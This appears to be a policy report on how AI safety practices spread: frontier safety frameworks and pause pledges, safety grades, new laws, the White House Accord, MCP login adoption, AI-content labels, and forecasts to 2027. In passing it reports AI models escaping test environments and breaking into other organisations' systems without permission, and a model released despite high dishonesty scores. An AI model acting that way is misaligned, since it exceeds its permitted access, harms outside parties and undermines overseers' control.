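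### Two firms and two stable outcomes

A small example shows when a commitment of this kind can last. Two developers each earn 10, in arbitrary units, before costs. Both have promised to hold back dangerous models until they have built proper safeguards, and keeping the promise costs a firm 2. A serious accident at either firm would bring restrictions on both. Each firm's expected loss from such an accident is 1 if both keep the promise, 5 if only one does and 6 if neither does. If only one keeps it, customers worth 1 move from that firm to its faster competitor.

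| | B keeps the promise | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| A drops it | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 7 by keeping it and 6 by dropping it, so A keeps it. If B drops it, A gets 2 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it, so A drops it too. The same is true for B. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both keep the promise and one where both drop it, as there were for the two airlines deciding whether to screen bags. Each developer gets 7 in the first and only 4 in the second.

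Each firm has to act on what it believes the other is doing. If A thinks B will keep the promise with probability p, A's expected payoff is 2 + 5p from keeping it and 4 + 2p from dropping it. Keeping it is better only if p is above two-thirds. Even a false rumour that B is cutting corners could therefore end the commitment at both firms. OpenAI's requirement to rigorously confirm a rival's conduct guards against this, and a trustworthy external audit of each firm would also help.

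The result also depends on how many customers the faster firm wins. If it won customers worth 3 instead of 1, a firm that dropped the promise alone would get 8, more than the 7 it gets when both keep it. Both firms would then drop the promise unless something restrained them. A competitor clause could do so, because if B knows that A would notice and quickly drop the promise too, B can expect to end up with 4, not 8. So a competitor clause can help maintain a baseline when firms can see what their rivals do, but it can weaken the baseline when they can't or when one firm doesn't care.

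OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 doesn't fit the pessimistic version of this example. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was about to release and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It did not make these steps conditional on what its rivals did. It also expanded automated monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI acted after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so its expected loss from another accident had probably risen sharply.

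The same episode shows how quickly a framework can fall behind the models it covers. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level for hacking, and was only then rewriting the framework. The rewrite could tighten, loosen or remove the competitor clause.

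### Grades for nine developers

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index lists the retreat from earlier promises among its main findings. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area, and the Institute averaged their grades. The overall score uses the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

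| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

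The Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some cited their competitors as a reason. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its framework. Even with the weaker promises, Anthropic's framework still has the best grade, ahead of those of companies that had promised less from the start.

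Grades fell for four of the eight companies that had an earlier grade, and rose only for Meta. This is weak evidence that conduct got worse, because the Institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use. The grades also depend heavily on judgement, since reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. The Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

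The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is also an advocacy group that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the Institute's policy. The finding about pause pledges doesn't depend on the grades, though, and anyone can check it for Anthropic by comparing the company's old and new policies.

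The Index also describes a newer kind of conditional promise. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But each wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and no company offered to go first. In the two-firm example, this means each company would move only if p were close to 1, and the real industry has far more than two firms.

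### What the new laws require

A law can change these calculations by making it costly for a developer to drop a commitment, whatever its rivals do. Three sets of rules now cover frontier safety frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets the binding AI Act.

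| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same group | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Give a framework and reports on each model to the EU's AI Office; report serious incidents |
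| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | EU can impose fines from August 2026 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still applies to Meta, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

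The maximum penalties differ widely. Gallagher argues that a $1 million fine deters little when Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and the EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million. In the two-firm example, a fine of 3% of earnings, if sure to be imposed, would lower how confident each firm must be that the other will keep its promise from 67% to 57%. The fine would have to exceed 20% to make a firm keep its promise even after its rival had dropped it. These figures are illustrative, and a company also has to consider lawsuits and its reputation, but they suggest that the American fines alone change little.

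The laws also differ in what a framework must contain. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but largely lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. The Code requires more. METR (2025) compared the two and notes that the Code's signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which must go beyond existing best practice. This wording ties a company's duties to the most careful developer, rather than to the least careful as a competitor clause does. Its effect will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets it.

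Developers published several documents as the deadlines approached. Anthropic and xAI issued documents in the last two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind updated its framework on 17 April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, about two months before the EU could start issuing fines. The Future of Life Institute found the new documents more complete than the old ones, but said they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

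### One document for the law and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents, one of them for legal requirements. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law, while its Frontier Governance Framework covers specific legal duties. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's legal document is much thinner than that policy. It defines levels of risk but doesn't bind the company to particular safeguards at each level. Anthropic's most detailed promises are therefore in the document that the law doesn't enforce.

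Anthropic can change that document whenever its board approves, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, gained the power to approve external reviewers. Others loosened internal checks. The full risk reports used to go to all staff with ordinary clearance, but Anthropic now only has to share them with 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly edited version. Anthropic announces each change and records it in a public log, but nobody outside the company can prevent it.

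A developer can revise its legal document too. Under SB 53, it must publish a material change within 30 days and give its reasons. The law mainly makes a company liable if it breaks its current rules or misleads the public about following them. If Anthropic had used its old policy as its legal document, it could still have removed the promise to pause as long as it explained why, which it did anyway. But until it removed the promise, training a more capable model without the required safeguards could have been illegal. Companies therefore have a reason to put as little as possible in the legal document.

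Google has not split its framework in this way. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* approves of this. It is a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, which had argued that separate legal documents were unnecessary. The commentary also criticises Google for not saying who can block a release or when outside experts will take part.

Vague wording makes any of these documents harder to enforce. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework appeared to require that models with that rating have safeguards against their own misbehavior. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven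 Adler, found the wording clear. As Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the question before the release.

xAI's case turned on scope. In August 2025 it set a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.

The American laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Six months later, it turned to a voluntary agreement.

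### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control over their most capable models:

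- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

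The Accord followed a series of accidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

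Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although both have published safety frameworks and own a large share of the world's AI computing capacity. Mistral did not sign either, and no Chinese developer did, so the Accord covers a smaller share of the market by use than by spending.

The Accord creates no legal requirements and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. The government does have stronger powers. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

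At first the Accord had no deadlines. In early December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, and the White House published them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for the independent board committee to meet to review compliance.

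These dates make the Accord easier to check than the voluntary commitments of 2023. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name. But hiring an auditor is only formal adoption, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they might use to judge the controls. Each company will write those standards itself. In an earlier discussion, Gallagher warned that audits achieve little if the standards behind them are hollow.

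The published deadlines also don't specify who counts as an independent auditor, how much access auditors will get to unreleased models and internal records, or what happens if a company fails an audit. Under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The public may see no more than a statement that an audit took place, which is roughly what outsiders could see of DigiNotar's audit before the company collapsed.

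The Accord may change Anthropic's practices the least, because the company has already promised an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures. Anthropic also lets the external reviewers of its risk reports publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. Google has promised only to involve outsiders where required or appropriate, so an audit with real access would be a bigger change for Google.

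## Agent protocols and content labels: AI standards that need many adopters

Only a few dozen companies could publish a frontier safety framework, and outsiders usually can't tell whether those that do are following it. Two other AI safety practices are more like HTTPS and DMARC: requiring a login before an AI agent can use an online service, and labelling images and videos made with AI. Both depend on thousands of independent parties, and outsiders can measure some of the adoption directly. A researcher can connect to a server and see whether it requires a login, or upload an AI-made picture and see whether a label appears.

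### How the Model Context Protocol spread

An AI agent needs tools for tasks beyond producing text, such as reading a calendar or sending an email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools. The owner of a service runs an MCP server, a small program that lists the available tools and carries out the agent's requests. Applications such as Claude and ChatGPT contain the client that connects to the server.

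A company that sets up an MCP server can reach users of every application that supports the protocol, which gives it a commercial reason to adopt MCP. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, began supporting MCP in March 2025. Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had also adopted it by December, according to the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. That month Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation.

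Bucknall and colleagues report over 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, citing Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Stein gathered 73,338 candidates from the code-sharing site GitHub and an MCP directory. After Stein removed duplicates, unrelated code and projects that nobody had marked as a favourite, 19,388 servers remained, offering 177,436 tools. These are published programs, each of which may run on many computers or on none.

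Use has kept growing since then. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

### An optional login

Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer. Others are remote, and anyone who finds one on the internet can try to connect to it, so a login matters most for remote servers.

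The first version of MCP had no login requirement. In March 2025 the specification added rules for OAuth, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", which lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The current version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), still calls authorization "OPTIONAL", so the owner of a remote server can follow the specification without asking anyone to log in. Its strict rules apply only to those who choose to support authorization. For example, their servers must check that each access token, the digital pass an application presents, was issued for that server. The specification recommends, but does not require, that applications request only the permissions they need.

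Three studies have tested how many live servers require a login. *Exposing the Unseen*, an early scan by Imri Goldberg for the security company Knostic, checked a sample by hand. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found far more servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also searched software directories.

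| Study | Live servers found | Servers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 1,862 | 119 | All listed their tools without a login |
| Zhou and colleagues (May 2026) | 7,973 | 7,973 | 40.6% had no login, 30.5% used OAuth and 29.0% used a fixed key or token |
| Padilla (July 2026) | 640 | 414 | 91.8% did not use OAuth |

These results don't show a trend, because the studies found their servers in different ways and counted different things. Some of the servers in Padilla's 91.8% may use a fixed key instead of OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.6%.

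The share of servers without a login is also a poor measure of how much sensitive data is exposed. A server that only reports the weather doesn't need a login. Most of the unprotected servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 of a company's customer records. Servers also vary widely in popularity. In Stein's data, those published by registered companies accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads but only about 5% of the tools.

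A server can have a login that doesn't work properly. Zhou and colleagues were able to test OAuth from start to finish on 119 servers, and found at least one flaw in each. By the strict standard of having no flaws, none had adopted OAuth effectively.

A few companies could make logins more common by changing their defaults. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a scan by the security company Censys, found 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026. Amazon's networks hosted 22% of them, and eight networks hosted 41%. As with encryption, a host can't easily add a login for customers who run their own server software. But Padilla points out that some popular hosting platforms give each new server a public address without requiring a login, and those platforms could change that default.

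AI coding tools may have even more influence. Stein found signs of AI help in 62% of the new servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code had contributed to 69% of the AI-assisted servers. If Claude Code included a login by default, many servers would require one even if their owners hadn't thought about it.

### Whether security costs more when it comes late

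Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP could repeat the internet's experience, in which adding security late was expensive. They say a secure version has to keep working with everything people have already built. They also give an economic reason, which is that early adopters bear the expense of security while its benefit depends on others adopting it too, as in the tipping-point model. People used to a cheap, insecure version may also refuse to pay for security that they would have accepted from the start.

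MCP has already run into this practical problem. Its first OAuth rules let applications register themselves with a server automatically, but many server developers lacked the expertise to set this up correctly. In November 2025 the specification switched to a different method but kept the old one so that existing servers would still work. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of 2,428 servers with OAuth advertised the old method. The July 2026 specification discourages it but still allows it.

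In a second example, OX Security reported in April 2026 a weakness in how applications start servers on the user's own computer. One proposed fix was to start only verified servers, which would have stopped every existing local server from launching until its developer published a new description file. Anthropic said that application makers were responsible for the safeguards.

Remote servers may be easier to change than websites were. Padilla found that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later. If developers replace short-lived servers with ones built from newer kits, better defaults could spread without anyone persuading the owners of old servers to update them. However, the servers that businesses rely on probably last longer, and a missing login matters most on those.

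Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured whether MCP already has a security deficit. They also concede several differences from the early internet:

- Public money, mainly from the US Department of Defense, paid for the internet's protocols over decades. Companies developed the AI protocols in months.
- MCP reached its 70,000 potential servers in about 15 months, whereas the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. (Stein could verify only about a quarter of those servers, so this exaggerates the difference.)
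- MCP's users are still mostly technical, and it isn't clear that the general public will follow, as it did with the internet.
- AI models change every few months, so their weaknesses do too. A new model may resist manipulation better than the last one, or worse.

They also note that many security problems with AI agents have no reliable technical solution yet. This is probably the biggest weakness in the comparison with HTTPS, which worked well for years before most websites used it. Wider use of logins would prevent only some of what can go wrong with an agent.

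### Who decides what MCP requires

Eight companies have most of the power in the Agentic AI Foundation: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a seat on the governing board and another on the technical committee. The next tier of members shares one board seat, and members below that have none. The charter limits the top tier to eight members. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to it.

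MCP has two lead maintainers, who serve for life and have the final say over the specification. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet standards. There, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints the leaders, and participants can start a process to remove them. Even so, the most influential tenth of authors wrote 32% to 42% of the task force's draft standards in the 2010s.

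Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that anyone has abused this power, and they accept that concentrated control might make MCP more secure. The web's history gives this some support, since Google made certificate logging nearly universal by requiring it in Chrome. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also make major applications that connect to MCP servers, so they could refuse servers that don't require a login. But each company wants its application to work with as many tools as possible, so each has a reason not to refuse first.

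### Signed records and hidden watermarks

An AI company can mark a picture visibly, as Snapchat does with a small ghost icon, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). It can also add a note to the file's metadata, which stores details such as a photo's date. Both kinds of label are easy to remove.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed records called Content Credentials. Each record states where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The software that creates the record ties it to the file cryptographically and signs it with the same kind of certificate that HTTPS uses. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators can all attach records. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) emphasises that a record describes a file's history and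 doesn't show that the picture is truthful. For example, a real photo of a staged event could have a valid record.

A hidden watermark is a pattern in the picture itself that people can't see but a detector can find. Google adds one called SynthID to media made with its AI tools, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026). A watermark can survive after the signed record is gone, but you need the right detector to check for it.

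A missing mark doesn't show whether a picture is real, because an unmarked picture may be a photo from an older camera or an AI image that has lost its record. In the same way, an unsigned email may be genuine or forged. Social platforms can't reject every unmarked picture, because they would also reject most real photos.

### One image from generator to viewer

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for AI labels a day later (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Their test closely resembled what happens when someone makes a realistic picture of a person with ChatGPT, saves it to a phone and posts it online.

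The ChatGPT picture starts out with metadata, a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. Fifteen of the 17 files had at least one machine-readable signal. The other two, from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark.

A picture is likely to first lose its provenance record in the phone's camera roll. Saving the original file can preserve the record, but a screenshot creates a new file without it, and converting the picture to another format can remove it. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found in March 2026 that the device used for uploading affected whether a platform added a label.

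The platform then has to look for the signals and act on them. Instagram and X labelled the ChatGPT picture but TikTok didn't, although TikTok says it checks for C2PA records. Google's Gemini was the only tool whose files all the platforms labelled.

Sometimes the companies use different signals. Meta marks its AI images using a metadata field from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images in Indicator's March test, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check that field and missed them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms do read content records but sometimes use them internally without showing them to users.

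Platforms also remove most signals from the files they publish. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, the signals that usually survived were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. So if someone copies a picture from one platform to another, the second platform has fewer signals to check. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a new record to files it had labelled.

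Finally, the viewer has to notice the label. All the labels Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Instagram labelled 82% of the test uploads, so if 60% of those labels were visible, about half of the uploads would have had a label viewers could see without clicking.

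### How often labels appear

| Test | What the researchers checked | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, posted on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 test uploads on four platforms | 61% overall: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |
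| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes that other people had posted | 33% |

Instagram's labelling of AI-generated content probably did improve. In Indicator's test, Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images made with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Six months later, it labelled all five files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with tools from the same three companies. Five files are too few to estimate a precise rate, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

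Labels were much rarer on the deepfakes that other people had posted. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They counted 43 as deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes that could pass as authentic, and only 14 of those had a label. With so few deepfakes, the true share with labels could plausibly be from about 20% to 48%. They counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

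The test uploads came straight from the generators, but someone who wants to deceive people can remove the signals or use a tool that adds none. Honest creators may also avoid labels, because some studies have found that labelled posts get less engagement. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling only some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

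### What the EU and California require

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of AI generators must put machine-readable marks on everything their systems produce. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it, unless the use is purely personal, which exempts many social media users. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market. The September upload test fell within that grace period, so it can't show how well AI companies comply once the marking duty covers older systems too.

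A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks, such as those to elections and public health. The law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this, but doesn't strictly require them or say how platforms should detect AI content.

California deals more directly with the signals that platforms remove. Its AI Transparency Act, amended in 2025 by AB 853, covers makers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026, they have had to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for detecting their own content. From January 2027, large platforms must check for standard provenance data and show users what they find, and they must not knowingly remove the data. Separate duties for makers of cameras and phones begin in 2028.

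Ten days after the first California deadline, Indicator reported that it had found detectors from only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of the detectors. Some of the thirteen companies may be outside the law's scope.

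## Forecasts for AI safety practices to the end of 2027

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few people are left to adopt them. The logistic curve describes this pattern. If adoption levels off at a ceiling K, the share of adopters at time t is

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where r is the speed of adoption and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of the ceiling.

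Once the ceiling K is chosen, two measurements of the share s are enough to fit the curve, because ln(s / (K − s)) rises by r every year. Google measured HTTPS at roughly 40% of Chrome's page loads at the start of 2015 and roughly 95% at the start of 2020. With a ceiling of 97%, the logarithm rises from −0.35 to 3.86 over those five years, so r is about 0.84. Growth from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 2 ln(9)/r years, which is about 5.2 years. With a ceiling of 100%, r is about 0.67 and the same growth takes about 6.6 years.

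Nobody in 2015 could have known which ceiling was right. Both curves also overestimate HTTPS use in September 2016, putting it at 68% to 72% when just over half of Chrome's desktop page loads used it. A straight line between the start and end points gives 59%, which is closer.

### Too few developers for a curve

Adoption follows a smooth curve only when many adopters decide separately, so that each decision has little effect on the overall rate. In a group of five to twenty AI developers, one company's decision changes that rate by 5 to 20 percentage points.

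Forecasts from fitted curves can be badly wrong, as frontier safety frameworks show. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, five had published a framework by the end of July 2024 and twelve by mid-February 2025. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, predicts that about 99% would have published by September 2026. The actual share was still 60%, because most of the rise came from companies responding to a single summit deadline.

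For a group this small, it is more useful to list the companies, find the dates by which they must decide, and ask what each would gain or lose.

### Five questions from the internet cases

The internet protections that spread differ from those that stalled, or that spread only on paper, in their answers to five questions:

- Can outsiders check the practice? Chrome can tell whether a certificate authority has logged a certificate each time it connects to a site. Nobody outside DigiNotar could see its weak password.
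- Can a gatekeeper shut out those who refuse? Google could reject unlogged certificates, but no browser maker could afford to reject every unsigned .com domain.
- Can a host switch it on for others? Google gave post-quantum encryption to all of its mail customers in the British study. No host can safely enforce DMARC for a customer without knowing which services send that customer's mail.
- Does it cost the adopter a competitive lead? Encrypting a website took money and effort, but it rarely handed customers to a rival.
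- Does the required minimum itself protect anyone? A logged certificate is open to public inspection at once, while a DMARC record set to p=none blocks nothing.

Certificate logging does well on all five questions, and it became nearly universal within a few years of Google's first requirement. DMARC does well on the first two questions and badly on the last, and many more domains publish a DMARC record than enforce a policy. DNSSEC had no gatekeeper, and it spread mainly where registries paid registrars to switch it on for their customers.

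These questions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, which is partly why they fit those cases well. Nobody has yet tested them on new cases. The answers for six AI practices are mostly discouraging.

| Practice | Can outsiders check it? | Can a gatekeeper shut out refusers? | Can a host switch it on? | Does it cost a lead? | Does the minimum protect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
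| Published frameworks | Yes | No, though states can fine large developers | No | Hardly | No |
| External audits with published findings | Only as far as the report goes | No | No | Somewhat, if findings reveal trade secrets | Depends on what the auditor examines |
| Binding conditions for pausing | Not until a model meets one | No | No | Yes, possibly months | No minimum exists |
| Disclosed security for model weights | Hardly | No | Partly, through cloud companies | Hardly | No, a description is enough |
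| Login on agent tool servers | Yes | Yes, makers of agent applications | Partly | No | No, the login is optional |
| Labels that survive to the viewer | Yes | No, because most real photos are unmarked too | Yes, AI generators and platforms | Slightly, through lower engagement | Partly |

### The estimates

The estimates below are this report's own, made in early December 2026 using judgement rather than a formula. Each range has roughly an 80% chance of containing the result. The "six signatories" are the companies that signed the White House Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

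| Practice | Original estimate for 31 December 2027 | Closest internet case | Event that would change it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | 12 to 16 companies, most likely 14 | DMARC records set to p=none | Congress overrides state AI laws, or China requires public frameworks |
| External audits with published findings | 70% that at least one of the six signatories has one, 25% that at least three do | Audits of certificate authorities | A federal rule that auditors' reports must be public |
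| Binding conditions for pausing | 10% that at least two leading developers are bound | Shorter certificate lifetimes | An agreement that binds American and Chinese developers at once |
| Disclosed security for model weights | 25% that at least three of the six signatories give outside confirmation | DigiNotar's hidden server faults | A confirmed theft of a leading model |
| Login on agent tool servers | 60% to 80% of live remote servers | HTTPS on small websites | A major agent application refuses servers without a login |
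| Labels that survive to the viewer | 30% to 55% of deepfakes posted by ordinary users | Mailing lists that break email signatures | California penalises a large platform for missing labels |

### Frameworks and audits

Readers can test the forecast for frameworks by counting the companies whose websites carry a qualifying document on 31 December 2027. To qualify, a document must name at least one severe risk and specify what would trigger action and what the company would then do. A document that only a regulator can read doesn't count.

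The test counts companies because counting documents can give a false impression of growth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that industry commitments have expanded and that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. According to Zhu's dates, however, no company published its first framework after February 2025.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law, after California and New York, and the three laws are similar. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the result a de facto national standard because developers operate nationwide. But the laws require safety frameworks only from large developers, and the best-known ones already have one. New published frameworks will probably come from companies that grow large enough for the laws to cover them,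 or from Mistral if it publishes what it has to show the EU. A merger could reduce the number of companies with a published framework.

The count is also a poor measure of the frameworks' quality. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. If it accepts vague ones, publishing a framework could become like publishing a DMARC policy of p=none, which doesn't ask receivers to block mail that fails the check.

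Audits will also become a legal requirement in Illinois, but only from 1 January 2028, just after the forecast period ends. Illinois is the first state to require them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the rules in California, New York and the EU, under which developers generally assess and disclose their own risks. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, but nothing would oblige them to publish its results.

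That leaves the Accord as the main source of audits in 2027, although Stan notes that its auditors have no deadline for finishing.

There is some precedent for letting outside evaluators publish what they find. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR states that, except where noted in the report, it left out nothing important to its conclusions. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they fear exposing trade secrets.

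For the forecast to come true, an outside body must have written a public report that states which of the company's safety commitments or controls it checked and whether the company met them. The report may be redacted. A company's own summary doesn't count, and neither does a report like METR's, which assesses risk without checking whether a company kept its commitments.

The odds depend heavily on whether the companies decide independently. If each of the six had a 30% chance of publishing such a report and decided independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one published and a 26% chance that at least three did. If they instead all made the same decision, both chances would be 30%. In practice their decisions will be partly linked, and Anthropic, which has already promised regular outside reviews, is more likely to publish than Nvidia. The estimates of 70% and 25% allow for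 both the links and the differences between companies.

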